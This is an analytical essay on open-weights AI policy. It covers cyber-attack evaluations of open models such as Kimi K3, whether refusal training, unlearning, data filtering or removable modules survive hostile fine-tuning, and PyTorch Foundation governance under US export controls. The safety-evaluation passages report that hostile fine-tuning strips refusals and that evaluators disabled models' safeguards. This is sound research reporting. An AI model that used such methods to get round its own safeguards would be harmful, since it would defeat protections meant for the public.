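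Open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI described the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. But it warned that open models might not keep pace with the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

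Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models when it came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

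The gap was wider on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best closed models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The two agencies had turned off the American models' safeguards, which are normally on for the public. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

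These results make it hard to argue that open-weights models are too weak to matter, but they don't show that releasing them helps attackers more than defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the tests measured only attacks. None of the studies gave attackers and defenders the same model to compare how much each benefited. The cyber results also provide little evidence about biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the biggest advantage.

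### Whether safeguards can survive release

Open weights would be much easier to defend if developers could keep dangerous capabilities out of them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't do this, because the knowledge remains and further training can easily undo the refusals. Methods that try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model are only somewhat better. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

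A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats. According to the Singapore report, filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning this material through fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

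It is unclear how far this protection goes. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering didn't work for gpt-oss. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises the more basic objection that two models can give the same answers but store their information in differently arranged weights, which makes one slower to retrain than the other. The October paper reports that changing only this arrangement reproduced the apparent resistance of O'Brien's filtered model in an unfiltered one, and that doing so took few resources. If that result is correct, the earlier results don't show that filtering itself makes a model hard to retrain.

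Amodei pointed to another approach, in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to removable parts of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and trained each one mainly on text about its subject. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the text, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of the missing material. A developer could keep the full model for vetted users and publish a version without the modules.

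The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that their test represents an attacker with limited data, and that some subjects may be impossible to separate. Cybersecurity may be one of them, since finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Removing that knowledge would make a model less dangerous, but also remove the defensive benefits that the Linux Foundation wants from open weights.

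### Which test results would matter

Testing can also support releasing weights. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a private copy to be as dangerous as the company could make it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even this version didn't reach the company's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weights model already scored about as well. More results like these for stronger models should persuade people on Amodei's side that release adds little risk. They would need to look at the trend across releases as well as each model, because small increases in risk could add up.

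A direct test of defense would provide the strongest evidence for the Linux Foundation's view. Researchers could give attackers and defenders the same open-weights model on a realistic network and measure whether the defenders find and fix flaws before the attackers exploit them. They could repeat the test with the defenders using a closed model through a vetted-access program. If the defenders did equally well, open weights would be less important for security, though still useful to organizations that can't send their data elsewhere or get into such a program.

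The letter's signatories should worry if an open-weights model regularly broke into well-defended networks before their owners could fix the flaws it used. They should also worry if, in a controlled study, people without specialist training used a fine-tuned open model to complete important steps toward a biological weapon that they couldn't manage with existing tools. The signatories could still argue that other countries would release similar models anyway. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that this concern is a reason for the United States to develop safer open-weights models of its own.

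Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and at least one Chinese developer has moved toward it voluntarily. Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI published joint guidelines in November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends judging an open-weights model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and setting stricter limits than for a closed model. It advises developers to release weights fully only if the risk is acceptable even after such changes, and otherwise to restrict or delay release. Z.ai followed a similar process for GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai still made the final decision about its own product, whereas Amodei wants testing to be mandatory.

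## Whether neutral governance spreads advanced AI too widely

Amodei's main concern is authoritarian governments building powerful models. Testing models before release would not address this, so he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. But chips need software, and some of the companies adapting PyTorch to Chinese chips now have seats on the PyTorch Foundation's board.

Huawei, which makes the Ascend line of AI chips, joined the foundation in October 2023 and received a board seat. The PyTorch Foundation (2023) announced that Huawei would keep optimizing PyTorch for Ascend. On September 8, 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined as Platinum members and also received board seats. Ant Group, which The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members* describes as an affiliate of Alibaba, became a Gold member. The PyTorch Foundation says more than 250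 organizations in China contribute to its projects.

### Why competitors build one framework together

An AI chip is hard to sell until developers' programs run on it. When a PyTorch program multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch checks what kind of chip holds them and calls a routine written for that chip. Chipmakers write many of these routines themselves and have to update them as PyTorch changes. Once the routines work well, a customer can move an existing program to the chip with few changes.

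Companies took a bigger risk in adding support for their chips to PyTorch while Meta controlled it, because Meta could have dropped that support after they had paid for it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A neutral foundation reduces it because no single company makes the decision. Competitors also save money by sharing the work. Collier, the foundation's director, said in The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation* that "almost everyone's trying to solve the same set of problems". Customers gain too, since a company whose models run on both AMD's and Nvidia's chips can switch if one supplier raises its prices.

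### What happened when Meta gave up control

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, tested the hold-up explanation with GitHub's record of changes to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. About a third of the 4,138 contributors worked for Meta, and they made more than 70 percent of the changes. Yue and Nagle recorded whether each person had changed any code each month. They compared chipmakers' employees with those of other companies, and with people who had no known company, before and after the move to the foundation. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because Meta had already told some future members about the plan.

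The share of chipmakers' contributors who were active in an average month rose from about 10 percent before the transition to about 20 percent afterward. Yue and Nagle report this as a 47 percent increase, but by their own estimates the share doubled. They seem to have divided the increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one. Among contributors from cloud companies and application developers, the share fell from about 12 to 11 percent. This fits the hold-up explanation, because these companies rely only on PyTorch's general features, which Meta was unlikely to remove.

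Meta's participation rose during the transition and then fell sharply, as some of its experienced contributors left the project. As a result, PyTorch gained very little overall.

ChatGPT came out two months after the move, so chipmakers might have become more active anyway. To check, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control. Chipmakers' participation there did not rise relative to that of other companies.

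Nvidia was the only chipmaker that became less active on PyTorch. Yue and Nagle suggest that it had little to fear from Meta in the first place, because its chips were too popular for PyTorch to drop. Board seats don't explain the increase in activity among other chipmakers, since it came from companies that were not on the original board.

The study has several weaknesses. The move affected everyone who worked on PyTorch, so there was no untouched group to compare them with, and the number of changes is a poor measure of their value. Nagle's laboratory also receives funding from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although the paper states that neither had a role in the research. The main limitation for the dispute over China is that the data ends a month before Huawei joined. It includes only ten contributors and 21 changes from Alibaba Cloud.

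Even so, both sides of the debate can cite the result. If neutral governance made Intel and Apple more willing to adapt PyTorch to their chips, it probably makes Huawei and Cambricon more willing too.

### The wider economic benefits

The Linux Foundation also argues that open-source AI helps the economy. Meta paid for the foundation's best-known report on the subject, *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (May 2025), as Nagle acknowledged when presenting the findings in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025). According to Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), 89 percent of organizations that use AI use some open-source AI, and two-thirds of those surveyed believe it is cheaper to deploy than proprietary models. Small businesses adopt it more often than large ones.

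ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* quoted critics who thought the report served to market Llama. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, objected that neither Meta nor the report acknowledged that Llama isn't truly open source. The report's cost findings are also beliefs, which are weaker evidence than measured savings.

*The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025), a second commissioned report, cites an estimate that AI could raise productivity in some Asia-Pacific economies by up to $3.8 trillion through 2038. That figure covers all AI, including closed models. Neither report estimates how much of the benefit would disappear if a single company still controlled PyTorch.

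### The argument from chip controls

Amodei argues in Anthropic's July post that China makes too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States does, unless it gets American ones. He bases this on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling.

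Amodei does not mention PyTorch or its foundation. But one can infer an objection to the foundation from his argument, because the number of chips is only part of what determines computing power:

useful computing power = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed the software achieves

Export controls limit the first two terms, while better software raises the third. If better software let a Chinese laboratory's programs use 40 percent of its chips' top speed instead of 20 percent, the laboratory would gain as much as it would from doubling its supply of chips. Shared tools that make Ascend chips faster and easier to use could therefore partly offset the controls.

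This objection runs together three separate questions: who may use the code, who steers it, and how much it adds to scarce hardware.

### Who may use the code

Anyone may use PyTorch, including Huawei. The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover software that its developers have "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* concludes that its projects' published code falls outside the rules, and that EU law has a similar exclusion. Software with non-standard encryption may need an extra step, but this should matter little for PyTorch because it mostly does arithmetic.

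The exclusion for published material would not apply if an American engineer privately sent Huawei unpublished details of a chip's design. Meetings about budgets, events and marketing are outside the export rules because they involve no controlled technology. Work on technical standards has its own exclusion, but the Linux Foundation recommends extra steps when a participant may be on the Commerce Department's Entity List, or at least half owned by a company that is.

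Exporters generally need a license to send controlled goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List. The US Commerce Department added Huawei in 2019, as DigiTimes notes, and Cambricon in December 2022. Both can still download PyTorch, because published code is not controlled.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The June 2026 version, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), includes Huawei and Alibaba but not Cambricon or Ant Group. The notice cites links to two Chinese government bodies as grounds for listing Alibaba, one that supervises state-owned companies and one that oversees industry and technology.

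Being on the Pentagon's list does not make it illegal to deal with a company. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026), the Pentagon has been unable to sign most direct contracts with listed companies since June 30, 2026, and a broader restriction takes effect a year later. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that listed companies' business partners may also be subject to export rules on military users in China, but those rules apply only to controlled items.

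Alibaba sued in June to get off the list, ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) reported. In October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026), a federal judge ordered the government to stop enforcing a related rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba. The order did not address the listing itself.

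The law on published code is therefore fairly clear, and the Linux Foundation says changing it would take a major policy shift. Such a shift might not achieve much, since Chinese companies already have copies of the code. Researchers could test this by freezing a copy of PyTorch and vLLM and measuring how well it runs models released six months later. If the frozen copy soon fell behind, access to new versions would be worth restricting, at least in principle. Even then, Chinese engineers might be able to keep their own copy up to date. Alibaba Cloud already maintains its own version of PyTorch, according to the PyTorch Foundation, although that version closely follows the public one.

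### Who steers it

Three Chinese companies now have one board vote each. The board does not manage the code, but it may still influence which chips PyTorch supports. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that members had brought concerns about chip support to the board for strategic discussion.

Huawei seems to have gained more influence through engineering. Its board representative, Fred Li, said in the PyTorch Foundation's September announcement that Huawei helped start a working group on adding new chips, and that Ascend became the first additional platform in PyTorch. Huawei now wants "native" support, meaning the PyTorch project itself would develop, release and distribute the Ascend version. Cambricon has a similar aim. Native support would spare both companies much of the work of keeping separate code compatible with each new PyTorch version.

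Collier wrote in the OpenInfra Foundation's *Stewardship, Not Ownership* that the PyTorch Foundation works "without privileging any single contributor, vendor, or use case". PyTorch's developers review code in public, so outsiders can check this claim. They could compare how often maintainers accept changes from Huawei, Cambricon, AMD and Intel, and how long each company waits. They could also track who employs the maintainers and look for disputes in which a company prevailed despite the maintainers' technical objections.

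If the maintainers treated every company alike, that would address the worry that Chinese companies are taking over PyTorch, but not the worry about chip controls, because equal treatment is what Huawei needs to make its Ascend chips easier to use.

### How much it adds to scarce hardware

The best public evidence on what shared software can do for a less popular chip comes from AMD's chips. When vLLM first ran MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weights model, on AMD's MI355X, each chip produced 109.1 tokens a second with 32 requests at once. Engineers from AMD and the company Embedded LLM raised this to 342.4, according to vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026). At the old rate, a company with 1,000 chips would have needed about 2,100 more to get the same output. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports a larger gain for another model, 7.7-fold in 25 days.

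AMD caught up with Nvidia on one model, Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, uses a benchmark called AgentX to test how well chips serve AI agents. In August, its *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that AMD's MI355X gave more performance per dollar than a much larger Nvidia system at some response speeds. But AMD achieved this with its own engine, ATOM, and SemiAnalysis urged it to move the improvements into vLLM. By mid-October, vLLM's developers reported that their engine got as much output from each MI355X as from each Nvidia B300, according to the progress report Simpson compiled.

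AMD's chips do not match Nvidia's in every use. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token for GLM-5.3 when each user received 150 tokens a second. At that speed, AMD would have remained more expensive even if its chips had been free. A model that can run on many kinds of chip may still cost much more to run on some than on others.

These results are only weak evidence about China. AMD is an American company, and US export controls apply to its advanced chips too. Its engineers also had good hardware, and software can't push a weaker chip past its top speed. Much of the improvement came from fixing early versions that ran badly, so it won't continue at the same rate. The tests also measured serving models, while Amodei's argument is mainly about training them.

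American laboratories can also use the shared code. If an improvement doubled the output of every chip in both countries, China would have twice as much computing power but the same share of the total. Its share would grow only if the shared tools helped Chinese chips more than American ones. That is plausible for Huawei's Ascend chips, which have had less outside help than Nvidia's. But Huawei could do some of the work alone, and it has its own framework, MindSpore.

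The most useful test would be to train the same model twice on the same number of Ascend chips, once with the shared tools and once with only the tools Huawei could build and maintain alone. A 10 percent saving in training time would matter far less than the number of chips Huawei can make. Halving the time would be worth as much as doubling Huawei's chip production, and would give Amodei's supporters good reason to care who improves PyTorch.
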